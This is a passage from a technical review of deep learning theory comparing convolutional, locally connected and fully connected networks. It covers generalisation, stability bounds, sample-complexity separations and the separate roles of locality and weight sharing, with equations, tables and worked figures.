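Liu and colleagues infer that regularisation changes the search even far from any solution, by making bad regions look worse, as well as influencing the choice between solutions that fit equally well. This account fits the momentum result less well, because momentum does not penalise complicated functions. Momentum keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier steps, which can make the effective step up to ten times larger at the momentum value of 0.9 they used. Step size may therefore explain some of the recovery. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unusual step-size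 schedules might also let plain SGD escape, and they used standard schedules to exclude this effect.

Nobody starts practical training from weights that have memorised random labels. But if the result depends this much on the starting point, an explanation based on local search has to include why a random start leads to good solutions.

### Training without random batches

Noise from small batches turns out not to be essential. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step. With settings designed for SGD, this worked badly. They then changed the training method in stages:

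| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a larger step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and the cap closed most of the gap, so full-batch training had mainly suffered from too few steps and from instability. The penalty closed the rest. It comes from an analysis of SGD with steps of finite size, which finds that SGD behaves roughly as if it were minimising

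$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4|\mathcal B|}\sum_{B\in\mathcal B} \|\nabla L_B(w)\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the set of batches and $L_B$ is the loss on batch $B$. The extra term favours weights at which the loss is nearly level for each batch separately, not just on average. Adding the same penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy, which suggests that SGD already has this bias.

These runs still used random data augmentation, so Geiping and colleagues replaced it with a fixed set of ten altered copies of the training data. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% with no randomness after initialisation, and SGD reached 95.20% on the same copies.

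The experiment refutes the claim that batch noise is necessary. The optimiser's bias may still matter, because the penalty was added to imitate it. Full-batch gradient descent is also a local search.

### Guessing weights at random

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, removes local search altogether. They drew all the weights of a network at random, checked whether the network fitted the training labels, and repeated this until one did. They report that networks found by this method, called guess and check, had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

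The volume hypothesis is a proposed explanation for this result. Under this hypothesis, most of the weight space that fits the training data also generalises well, so even a random guess that fits the data will probably be a good one. Bad settings do exist, since in the same experiments the network could fit every training label and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

Chiang and colleagues tested guessing at a very small scale, using a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights on two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training images. If each guess labelled the images as randomly as coin tosses, it would fit all 32 about once in 4.3 billion attempts. For larger training sets, they used methods that change existing weights a little at a time. These methods don't use gradients, but they are still local searches, and Chiang and colleagues concede that these experiments do not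 directly support the volume hypothesis. They also compared guessing with SGD only among networks with similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. SGD did much better than guessing without this matching.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had held SGD back. Chiang and colleagues had drawn them from between −1 and 1, which produces large scores, so once SGD fits the labels, the loss and its gradient are tiny and learning almost stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from this start averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, against 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initialisation, SGD averaged 96.3%, while guessing did not improve. They also found that wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under guessing, whereas deeper networks were less accurate under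 both. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extends the comparison to ten classes and up to 600 training images. Guessing weight settings would take far too long at that size, so the paper estimates how many settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. It uses a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations it has already visited often. The correction needed to make the walk visit all combinations equally often indicates how common each one is.

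They applied this to small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. This may reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with other work that supports the volume hypothesis on larger training sets. But 600 images are only 1% of MNIST. Although each network had at least one convolutional layer, more than 99% of its weights were in fully connected layers, so we can learn little about convolution from this experiment.

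These results suggest that local search contributes to generalisation but is not its only source. *Neural Redshift* (2024) identifies the architecture as the other source. Networks with random weights usually compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data tends to generalise. Guessing no longer produced good solutions with an architecture that lacked this bias towards simple functions.

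### The same search in two architectures

Local search alone cannot explain why CNNs generalise better than fully connected networks, because SGD trains both. They share small steps, random starting weights, noisy batches and the stability threshold $2/\eta$. The difference must therefore come from how the architecture changes the search.

The fully connected translation of a CNN, described earlier, shows this change. The CNN's possible settings, with their fixed zeros and identical copies of each filter, form a small linear subspace of the fully connected network's weight space. CNN training changes all copies of a filter by the same amount. If we remove these constraints, the network computes the same function until the next training step, when the copies can separate and the zeros can change.

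d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the constraints at different times during training. Their CNN had three convolutional layers with 64 channels each, and they trained it on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data. They saved the weights along the way, converted each saved network into its fully connected equivalent, and trained it without constraints for another 100 passes.

A CNN converted to a fully connected network before any training reached 62.5% accuracy on the test images, compared with about 72% for the CNN itself and 55% to 57.5% for a fully connected network with an ordinary random start. The converted network began with no learned filters, so its gain over the ordinary one came only from starting with the convolutional pattern of zeros and copies. Networks converted after about 20 passes through the training data did slightly better than the CNN, and those converted near the end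 of training stayed at its level.

The converted networks also kept most of their convolutional structure. Weights outside the filters' receptive fields made up at most 8% of the length of the weight vector, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. In the networks that beat the CNN, these weights formed clear silhouettes of shapes in the images, but they helped only in combination with the filters.

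d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that convolution matters mostly early in training, when it steers the search towards rare good regions that an ordinary fully connected network misses. Neyshabur reads the result in a similar way, as evidence that SGD has difficulty reaching convolutional solutions from elsewhere. One complication is that the converted networks trained with a step size of 0.01, while the CNN had used 0.1, which may account for some of their gain over the CNN. The pattern was similar with the Adam optimiser, and for AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

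The experiment supports a revised version of the local-search argument. Good solutions exist in the fully connected weight space, and SGD stays near them if it starts close enough. But this argument does not explain why the solutions near the convolutional subspace generalise.

### How stability limits a convolutional network

Liang and colleagues address this question for networks with two layers. They start from the condition that gradient descent has reached weights with $\lambda_{\max} \le 2/\eta$, and work out what it implies for a network whose hidden units depend only on small patches. An input has $d$ numbers, and the network takes $J$ patches $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(J)}$ of $m$ numbers each. It applies the same filters to all of them and averages:

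$$f(x) = \beta + \sum_k v_k\,\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^J \max\big(0,\; w_k\cdot x^{(j)} - b_k\big).$$

A filter fires on a patch when $w_k\cdot x^{(j)}$ exceeds its threshold $b_k$. Let $X$ be a patch drawn at random from all the patches in the training set. Divide the filter and its threshold by the filter's length, giving $u_k = w_k/\|w_k\|$ and $t_k = b_k/\|w_k\|$. Two quantities then describe how filter $k$ responds to the training patches:

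$$A_k = \mathbb E\big[\max(0, u_k\cdot X - t_k)\big], \qquad B_k = \sqrt{\Pr(u_k\cdot X > t_k)^2 + \big\|\mathbb E[X\,\mathbf 1\{u_k\cdot X > t_k\}]\big\|^2}.$$

$A_k$ is the filter's average response. $B_k$ grows with the share of patches on which the filter fires and with the average of those patches. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the filter fires and 0 otherwise.

The proof has three steps:

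1. For the squared loss, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. One comes from the gradients of the network's output, and the other from its remaining errors.
2. The largest eigenvalue of the first part is at least $1 + \sum_k (\|w_k\|^2A_k^2 + v_k^2B_k^2)$. Because $a^2+b^2 \ge 2ab$, this is at least $1 + 2\sum_k |v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,A_kB_k$.
3. The second part can lower the sharpness by at most $2(R+1)\sqrt{2L}$, where $R$ is the largest length of an input and $L$ is the training loss.

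Combining these with $\lambda_{\max}\le 2/\eta$ gives

$$\sum_k |v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,A_kB_k \;\le\; \frac1\eta - \frac12 + (R+1)\sqrt{2L}.$$

Without the factors $A_kB_k$, the left-hand side is the path norm. Rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the path norm unchanged, so the bound avoids the ambiguity that Dinh and colleagues found in sharpness.

The factor $A_kB_k$ determines how tightly stability limits a filter's weights. A filter that fires on half the patches, exceeding its threshold by 1 on average when it does, has a factor of at least 0.25. Without padding, each CIFAR-10 image has 900 patches of 3 by 3 pixels, so the training set has 45 million. A filter that fires on one of them has a factor of the order of $10^{-15}$, so stability barely limits its weights. The constraint therefore limits the weights of filters that respond to common patterns, but a network can still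 memorise if it can isolate individual patches.

### When the constraint works and when it fails

For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Liang and colleagues prove that the constraint makes the generalisation gap shrink as the number of training examples $n$ grows. If the network's outputs are bounded, the gap is with high probability at most a factor times

$$n^{-\frac{(d-m)(d+3)}{6d^2-2md+6d-6m}} = n^{-1/6+O(m/d)}.$$

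The second form holds for a fixed patch size and a large input. With $m = 27$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the sizes for 3 by 3 colour patches on CIFAR-10, the exponent is about −0.166, so halving the bound takes about 65 times as much data. Fully connected networks have no useful guarantee of this kind on these inputs. In high dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any training point on a sphere from the others, so a hidden unit can fire on one example alone. Small patches of the same images cluster near the origin, where they are much harder to separate this way.

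The rate is slow, and it is multiplied by a factor whose constants depend on $d$ and may be large. Liang and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous because it shrinks with more data, not because they obtain an informative error rate for a real data set. In their simulations, the gap shrank faster than the theorem guarantees, roughly as $n^{-0.34}$ for $d=100$ and $n^{-0.86}$ for $d=400$. For a fully connected network with only ten inputs, the gap hardly shrank at all.

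Another of their theorems shows when the constraint fails. Suppose no training patch is longer than 1, and every example with a non-zero label contains a patch of length exactly 1 that occurs nowhere else. A filter pointing in the direction of that patch, with a threshold just below 1, fires on it alone. With at most $n$ such filters, a network can fit any labels of size up to $D$, and its sharpness is at most

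$$1 + \frac{D^2+2/J^2}{n}.$$

For 50,000 examples with labels of ±1, this is about 1.00002. The network has memorised its data in a very flat region, so flatness does not guarantee generalisation, even for convolutional networks. Gradient descent also found memorising solutions in practice when Liang and colleagues trained the network on random patches from a sphere. The network fitted noisy labels while its sharpness stayed near the threshold.

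### Patches in real images

To test which case photographs resemble, Liang and colleagues sampled ten million 3 by 3 patches from CIFAR-10. Three of the 27 possible directions accounted for 90% of the variance between patches, while for whole images it took more than 100 of 3,072. They also measured the smallest share of the data that a flat cut through each point could separate from the rest, and found that patches were considerably harder to isolate than whole images.

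They then trained two networks of equal width on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, using full-batch gradient descent and a step size of 0.2. One had 3 by 3 filters and the other was fully connected. The sharpness of both settled near the threshold of 10, but only the fully connected network fitted the noise. The convolutional network's error levelled off near the amount of noise in the labels. As the theory predicts, the two networks gave very different results under the same limit on sharpness.

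The comparison does not show that stability caused the difference. A hidden unit in the convolutional network has 27 input weights, compared with 3,072 in the fully connected one, so the convolutional network may have been too small to fit the noise. Repeating the experiment with a much smaller step size would help distinguish these explanations, because it would loosen the stability constraint but leave the number of weights unchanged.

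In this theory, local connections matter more than weight sharing, since Liang and colleagues prove a similar result with separate filters at each position. Neyshabur likewise found that most of the gain in accuracy comes from locality.

The theorems apply only to two-layer networks trained with squared loss and plain gradient descent. In a deeper network, each layer after the first acts on patches of features that change during training, so measurements of raw image patches no longer determine the constraint. Liang and colleagues leave this case open. As informal support, they cite experiments in which a transformer's ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.9% as its input patches shrank from 16 to 2 pixels across. Splitting the image into more pieces without making the patches smaller gained almost nothing. However, small patches also preserve detail that large ones compress, which could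 improve accuracy even if stability had no effect.

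## Proofs that local filters and shared weights reduce the data needed

The stability theorem gives an upper bound on how badly a convolutional network generalises, but it doesn't show that fully connected networks do worse. To prove that convolution saves data, theorists also need a lower bound, which is a proof that fully connected networks need at least a certain large number of examples to learn some task.

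A lower bound on the number of examples a fully connected network needs cannot hold for every training algorithm, because such a network can imitate a convolutional one. An algorithm could set the unneeded weights to zero and keep the others equal wherever the convolutional network shares them, and it would need no more examples than the convolutional network does. A proof therefore has to rely on a property of commonly used algorithms, and Li and colleagues used the symmetry of training.

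### Training that treats all axes alike

An image with $d$ numbers is a point in a space with $d$ axes, one for each number. An orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates or reflects this space without changing any length or angle, so $R^TR = I$. Suppose someone applies the same $R$ to every training and test image. Each new number is then a mixture of many old pixels, and a person would usually see only noise. But a fully connected network trained by SGD from Gaussian starting weights performs just as well as before, for the following reasons:

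1. The network uses an image $x_i$ only through the product $Wx_i$, where $W$ contains the first layer's weights. If $Rx_i$ replaces $x_i$ and $WR^T$ replaces $W$, the product stays the same, because $WR^TRx_i = Wx_i$. The outputs and the loss therefore stay the same too.
2. The gradient for $W$ is $G = \sum_i \delta_i x_i^T$, where $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $Wx_i$. On the rotated images, the gradient is $\sum_i \delta_i x_i^TR^T = GR^T$.
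3. A gradient step therefore turns $WR^T$ into $(W-\eta G)R^T$, which is the original run's new weight matrix, rotated in the same way. The later layers change identically in both runs, so the correspondence survives every step.
4. Gaussian starting weights are as likely to be $WR^T$ as $W$, so both runs give the same distribution of predictions.

Li and colleagues call such a training procedure orthogonal-equivariant. The property holds for any depth, width and learning-rate schedule, and with momentum or weight decay. A CNN lacks it because the rows of $WR^T$ are generally not shifted copies of one small filter. Shuffling the pixels is one such $R$, so it did not affect the fully connected network in the compression experiments.

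A simple task shows how this symmetry can waste data. Each input has one non-zero entry, either +1 or −1, at one of $d$ positions, and its label is the sign of that entry. Suppose no training example has its non-zero entry at position 7. Reflecting the seventh axis leaves every training example unchanged but swaps the two test inputs at position 7. The algorithm has to treat these two inputs alike, so its expected error on them is 50%. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, at least half the positions are missing, and the overall expected error is at least 25%. A CNN that applies a one-entry filter at every position and sums the outputs has only one weight to learn, and a single example is enough to fix its sign.

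### A gap of order $d^2$

The main theorem of Li and colleagues concerns inputs of $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers. Call the two halves of the input $a$ and $b$. The label shows which of them has the larger sum of squares:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\big(\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2\big).$$

A CNN can square its filter outputs, add them up within each half and compare the totals. The number of weights this takes does not depend on $d$. For a target error of $\varepsilon$, the CNN needs on the order of $\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$ examples, however large the input is.

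For fully connected networks, the proof counts how many tasks the symmetry forces the algorithm to learn:

1. Rotating a Gaussian input does not change its distribution. An orthogonal-equivariant algorithm therefore needs as many examples for the labelling $h(x)$ as for $h(Ux)$, for every rotation $U$. If it can learn one of these labellings, it can learn all of them.
2. Many of these labellings are very different. Write $a = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (u-v)/\sqrt2$, so that $\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2 = 2u^Tv$. One rotation therefore turns the difference of squares into an inner product of the two halves, and rotating the second half as well gives $\text{sign}(u^TQv)$ for every orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix $Q$.
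3. Such a matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ free angles. One can choose at least $(C/\varepsilon)^{d(d-1)/2}$ of these labellings so that any two of them disagree on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, where $C$ is a constant.
4. The inputs have the same distribution under every labelling, so only the labels help to identify the right one. Each label provides at most one bit, and singling out one of $N$ labellings takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. The number of examples is therefore at least of order $d^2$.

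For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 1,536 and $Q$ has about 1.18 million free angles. The theorem includes an unspecified constant, so this figure indicates only the scale of the number of images needed.

Andrew Ng used the same symmetry in 2004, but his technique finds a task that is hard for a particular training algorithm, and a different learning rate might make that task easy. Li and colleagues prove that a single task is hard for every orthogonal-equivariant algorithm.

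Adam and AdaGrad adjust the step size for each weight separately, so they do not treat all rotations alike, but they still treat all orderings of the pixels alike. Li and colleagues test such algorithms on a ring of $d$ pixels, all black except for two white ones, where the task is to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. An algorithm that treats all orderings alike needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an expected error of 25%, which is 308 examples for 3,072 pixels. Nine examples are enough for a CNN to reach zero error with 99% probability.

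The Gaussian task has little in common with recognising objects, because its inputs are pure noise and its label depends on a total over half the input. Li and colleagues also tested a similar label on CIFAR-10 images, based on whether the red channel has a larger norm than the green one. The CNNs again did better than the fully connected networks, but the label was still artificial. The proof does not apply to photographs, because their distribution changes under rotation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, so even unlabelled images contain information about which pixels belong together, and a fully connected network can use it.

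### Removing one ingredient at a time

Li and colleagues compare complete CNNs with fully connected networks, so their theorem does not show how much comes from locality and how much from weight sharing. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, add locally connected networks to the comparison. Their inputs are $4d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is

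$$h(x) = \frac1d\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(x_{2i-1}^2-x_{2i}^2\big)\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(x_{2d+2i-1}^2-x_{2d+2i}^2\big)\right),$$

with a cap on its size and some noise in the training labels. Each bracket repeats one small calculation over many pairs of neighbours, which suits both local filters and shared weights. The convolutional and locally connected networks have filters that cover two numbers and move two places at a time, so each layer halves the length of the signal.

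The three architectures differ in how many variants of the task they have to distinguish:

- Training a fully connected network with SGD treats all rotations of the input alike, and these have on the order of $d^2$ free angles. The network needs at least on the order of $d^2$ examples.
- A locally connected network has separate weights for each of the $2d$ pairs. At the start of training, neither number in a pair has a special role, so swapping them in every image makes no difference to the algorithm. A swap reverses the sign of one term in the target, so the network has to learn a separate sign for each pair. This takes at least on the order of $d$ examples, and about that many are enough, apart from logarithmic factors.
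- A convolutional network uses the same two weights for every pair, so what it learns from one pair applies to all of them. About $\log^2 d$ examples are enough.

For $d = 1{,}024$ and base-2 logarithms, these rates are about a million, 1,024 and 100, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

The lower and upper bounds assume different training methods. The lower bounds apply to SGD and, for locally connected networks, also to Adam. The upper bounds apply to a network that exactly minimises the training loss plus a penalty on its weights, and Wang and Wu do not show that gradient descent finds this network.

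They also prove that a deep CNN with local filters can represent long-range patterns. A filter with weights (1, 0) keeps the left number of each pair, and one with weights (0, 1) keeps the right number. Each layer halves the list, so twelve layers can pick out any one of 4,096 numbers using only 24 weights. As a result, about $\log^2 d$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs, are enough to learn a suitably regular function of a few inputs, even when those inputs are far apart. In an experiment with 400 examples of 4,096 numbers each, CNNs learned both short-range and long-range functions. Fully connected networks and linear regression fitted the training data but failed on new inputs.

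### A signal that can appear anywhere

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object that these Gaussian tasks depend on an interaction between two halves of the input, which does not reflect the locality or translation invariance of images. In a photograph of a cat, a local pattern determines the label, and moving the pattern does not change the label. Their own task is closer to this. Each input has $k$ patches of $d$ numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed but unknown signal $w$ or its negative $-w$, and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ covers the whole input. The label is $+1$ for $w$ and $-1$ for $-w$.

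Each network has $k$ hidden units, and its activation function sets weak responses to zero:

$$\phi_b(z) = \max(0, z-b) - \max(0, -z-b).$$

A response between $-b$ and $b$ disappears, so noise from the other patches does not add up. For each architecture, the number of examples is proportional to $\sigma^2$ and also depends on $k$ and $d$:

- **Fully connected:** at least on the order of $k^2d$. The factor $d$ is the cost of learning a signal with $d$ numbers. One factor $k$ comes from learning it separately for each patch, and the other from finding where the patches are.
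- **Locally connected:** at least on the order of $kd$ and at most about $k(k+d)$. The architecture already specifies the patches, so one factor $k$ disappears.
- **Convolutional:** at most about $k+d$. All patches contribute to learning the same filter. Lahoti and colleagues expected a cost of only $d$, and attribute the extra $k$ to their analysis of gradient descent.

A 32 by 32 colour image divides into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so $k = 64$ and $d = 48$. If we ignore constants and the noise level, the fully connected network needs at least 196,608 examples, the locally connected one between 3,072 and 7,168, and the convolutional one at most 112. Unlike Wang and Wu, Lahoti and colleagues prove their upper bounds for a method similar to gradient descent that has the relevant symmetry.

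| Task | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, larger half | at most a constant | – | at least $d^2$ |
| Li and colleagues, two white pixels | at most a constant | – | at least $d$ |
| Wang and Wu | at most $\log^2 d$ | about $d$ | at least $d^2$ |
| Lahoti and colleagues | at most $k+d$ | between $kd$ and $k(k+d)$ | at least $k^2d$ |

The entries omit constants, the noise level and, in the last two rows, smaller logarithmic factors.

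In the last two rows, locality and weight sharing reduce the number of examples needed by similar factors. In Neyshabur's experiments on photographs, locality accounted for most of the gain. These experiments measure accuracy on a fixed training set, while the theorems concern how many examples are needed, so the results are not directly comparable. The tasks in the theorems also suit weight sharing unusually well. In the task of Lahoti and colleagues, the signal is equally likely to appear in every patch, looks the same everywhere and never crosses the border between two patches. In a photograph, an object such as a cat varies in pose, size and lighting, and its background is not independent noise.

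### Locality and the rate of learning

We can also compare local filters and shared weights by how fast the error falls as the training set grows. Without strong assumptions about the function, the error may fall only as $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ examples of $d$ numbers, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. At this rate, more data barely reduces the error for images with thousands of pixels. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, studied functions that add up contributions from small patches, $f(x) = \sum_i g(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the patch at position $i$.

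They learn these functions by kernel regression, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs. (Here a kernel is a measure of similarity, not a filter.) For a very wide network whose weights hardly move, training amounts to kernel regression with a particular kernel. With $N$ patches and a similarity measure $C$ for single patches, the kernels with and without weight sharing are

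$$K_{\text{conv}}(x,y) = \frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j} C(x_i,y_j), \qquad K_{\text{local}}(x,y) = \frac1N\sum_i C(x_i,y_i).$$

The convolutional kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other, while the local kernel compares only patches at the same position.

If the learner's patches contain $s$ numbers and are at least as large as those of the target function, Favero and colleagues find that the error falls as

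$$n^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{s},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how smooth $g$ is. The formula assumes that $g$ is not too smooth relative to the kernel. The exponent depends on the size of the patches but not on the size of the image. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes 8 times as much data for patches of three numbers and 512 times as much for patches of nine. If the patches are smaller than the target's, the error stops falling at some level above zero.

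Weight sharing reduces the number of examples needed to reach a given error by a factor of $N$, but it does not change the exponent. Without sharing, a local kernel has to learn $g$ separately at every position. With $N = 1{,}024$ and $\beta = 1/3$, sharing lowers the error about tenfold for any given number of examples. Locality therefore matters more as the data grow without limit, but for a fixed training set, weight sharing can matter just as much.

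Favero and colleagues derived the exponent with methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but it agreed with simulations on artificial data, even with only 100 to 1,000 examples. They also tested local kernels on CIFAR-10, where the error fell faster with smaller filters. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on locality and compositionality, draws the same conclusion about filter size. Kernel regression cannot discover which inputs matter, which is an important part of deep learning. The exponent therefore depends on the learner's patch size, even when the true patches are smaller.

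### When weight sharing has no effect

In one limiting case, weight sharing does not reduce the data needed. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) analyses networks with infinitely many channels, using Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. Bayesian inference averages over all weight settings, counting those that fit the data more heavily. In this limit, the network's predictions depend only on a covariance, which measures how similar its outputs are for two images when the weights are random.

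Let $K_{a,b}(x,x')$ be the covariance between the activations at position $a$ in image $x$ and position $b$ in image $x'$. Before the nonlinearity, a convolutional layer with filters of width $2m+1$ averages this quantity over matching offsets:

$$K_{a,b} \;\to\; \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2m+1}\sum_{r=-m}^{m} K_{a+r,\,b+r},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the variances of the weights and biases. If $a = b$, every term on the right also compares equal positions. A final fully connected layer has independent weights for each position, so it uses only these terms. Weight sharing affects only the covariances between different positions, and these never reach the output. The convolutional and locally connected networks therefore make identical predictions.

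With pooling, weight sharing does affect the predictions. If the network averages over positions before its last layer, its output depends on every pair of positions, as in the convolutional kernel above.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Novak and colleagues, however, finite CNNs trained by SGD did significantly better than locally connected networks, even without pooling. With careful tuning, they also did significantly better than their infinite counterparts. Translation equivariance therefore does not help in every kind of network or with every training method. Its benefit without pooling must come from something the infinite Bayesian limit leaves out.

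### How training finds a repeated feature

Two studies from October 2026 follow SGD directly. Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, ask how many examples it takes to discover a feature that occurs in $r$ shifted copies. The inputs are $d$ Gaussian numbers and the target is

$$f(x) = \frac1{\sqrt r}\sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \sigma\big((\Pi^jw)\cdot x\big),$$

where $\Pi$ shifts the feature $w$ around a ring and $\sigma$ is a known nonlinear function. Waber and colleagues compare three learners. One shares its weights across all $r$ shifts. Another has no shared weights but trains on all $r$ shifted copies of each example. The third has neither advantage.

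A learner succeeds when one of its weight vectors reaches a fixed correlation with one of the copies. The number of examples this takes depends on $p$, the lowest degree in the Hermite expansion of $\sigma$. When $p$ is larger, the gradient at a random start gives less information about which direction to move in. For $p \ge 3$, the first two learners need about $d^{p-1}$ examples and the third needs about $r\,d^{p-1}$. For a purely quadratic $\sigma$, the first two need about $d$ and the third about $rd$, but SGD then finds only the space that the copies span, not the individual copies.

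Data augmentation thus saves as many examples as weight sharing in this model, though each step takes more computation. Augmentation allows larger steps because it reduces the random variation in the gradient without changing its average. The result requires augmenting with every shift in the group and using the step sizes that Waber and colleagues prescribe. The model has no locality, because its feature covers the whole input.

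Mori and Weber include both locality and correlations between positions. Their inputs have $P$ positions with $D$ Gaussian features each, and a small convolutional network, the teacher, generates the labels. For very large $D$, they derive equations that describe the whole course of training exactly. If the positions are uncorrelated, the error of a locally connected network after $Pt$ steps equals that of a convolutional network after $t$ steps:

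$$\varepsilon_{\text{local}}(Pt) = \varepsilon_{\text{conv}}(t).$$

A shared filter receives a gradient contribution from every position in each example, while a separate filter receives one only from its own position. The factor of $P$ is exact here, whereas the earlier theorems give bounds or approximate rates. Simulations with $D = 1{,}000$ already match the equations.

Locality has a smaller effect in this model. A convolutional network whose filter is as wide as the teacher's learns from on the order of $D$ examples. With a wider filter, it needs on the order of $D\log D$, according to numerical solutions of the equations. A wider filter can hold the teacher's pattern in more than one place, so training first reaches a plateau where the filter is a symmetric compromise between these placements. The random start favours one placement by only about $1/\sqrt D$, and this difference has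 to grow exponentially before the network can settle on one.

### Correlated positions

Natural images are strongly correlated across space, so the exact $P$-fold relation does not hold for them. In Mori and Weber's simulation with four positions and a correlation of 0.5, the locally connected network learned faster than the convolutional one at the same learning rate, even without rescaling time.

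Correlation also affects the error that remains after long training on noisy labels. For a small learning rate $\eta$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $c$ between positions, the remaining errors are approximately

$$\varepsilon_{\text{local}} = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\pi}\,\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+2T}}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{conv}} = \varepsilon_{\text{local}} + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\pi}\,\frac{P(P-1)\,c}{\sqrt{(1+T)^2-T^2c^2}},$$

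where $T$ measures the size of the teacher's weights. With $P = 6$, $c = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, the convolutional network's error is about 3.2 times as large. A mistake in a shared filter affects every position, and when the positions are correlated, these effects add up. Separate filters make independent mistakes, which partly cancel.

This comparison uses the same learning rate for both networks. When Mori and Weber instead chose the best constant learning rate for each network and training length, the locally connected network did better in short runs with strong correlations, and the convolutional network did better in long runs. The convolutional network works best with a lower learning rate, which makes up for its greater sensitivity to noise.

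Correlation can therefore reduce or reverse the advantage of weight sharing, at least for a time. The size of this effect for photographs is unclear, because Mori and Weber assume that every pair of positions has the same correlation, whereas in natural images correlation falls with distance. Their equations allow for this case, but they leave it to future work. They also train on each example only once, so their results do not cover networks that memorise a finite training set.

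### Computation and hierarchy

Having enough examples does not help if gradient descent cannot make progress. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) studies labels that depend on $k$ consecutive bits out of $n$, at a fixed but unknown position. The hard case is parity, where each bit is $\pm1$ and the label is the product of the $k$ bits.

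For a fully connected network with one hidden layer, the gradient for an output weight at the start of training is, apart from its sign, the correlation between that hidden unit and the parity. On random bits, different parities are uncorrelated with each other. The squared correlations of one unit with all $\binom nk$ possible parities therefore add up to at most $c^2$, where $c$ is the unit's largest possible output. The random starting weights favour no ordering of the bits, so on average each parity gets an equal share. With $q$ hidden units,

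$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_u L\|^2 \le \frac{c^2q}{\binom nk},$$

where $u$ is the list of output weights. For 10 bits out of 1,024, a million hidden units and $c = 1$, the right-hand side is about $3\times10^{-18}$. The gradient for the first layer is also tiny, so training is stuck from the start unless the network is enormous.

Each filter in a convolutional network covers only consecutive bits, and ten bits have 1,024 possible patterns. About 95,000 random filters are enough for the first layer to distinguish all of them with 99% probability. The output layer then only has to learn which label each pattern has at the relevant position. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that gradient descent succeeds in polynomial time when $k$ is of order $\log n$. A locally connected network does equally well, because the relevant bits are always in the same position and sharing weights therefore gives no advantage.

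Lahoti and colleagues point out that this argument gives no lower bound on the number of examples, because it relies on the gradient being too small for a finite-precision computer to use. Parity is also unlike image recognition, because changing one relevant bit always reverses the label.

Most of these tasks have only one level of structure, whereas objects in images have parts, which have smaller parts of their own. A compositional function has a similar form, for example

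$$f(x_1,\dots,x_4) = h\big(g_1(x_1,x_2),\,g_2(x_3,x_4)\big).$$

According to Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues proved in 2017 that deep networks can approximate local functions of this kind with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones. The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that training finds them. Fully connected networks can also be deep, so this advantage is not specific to convolutional networks.

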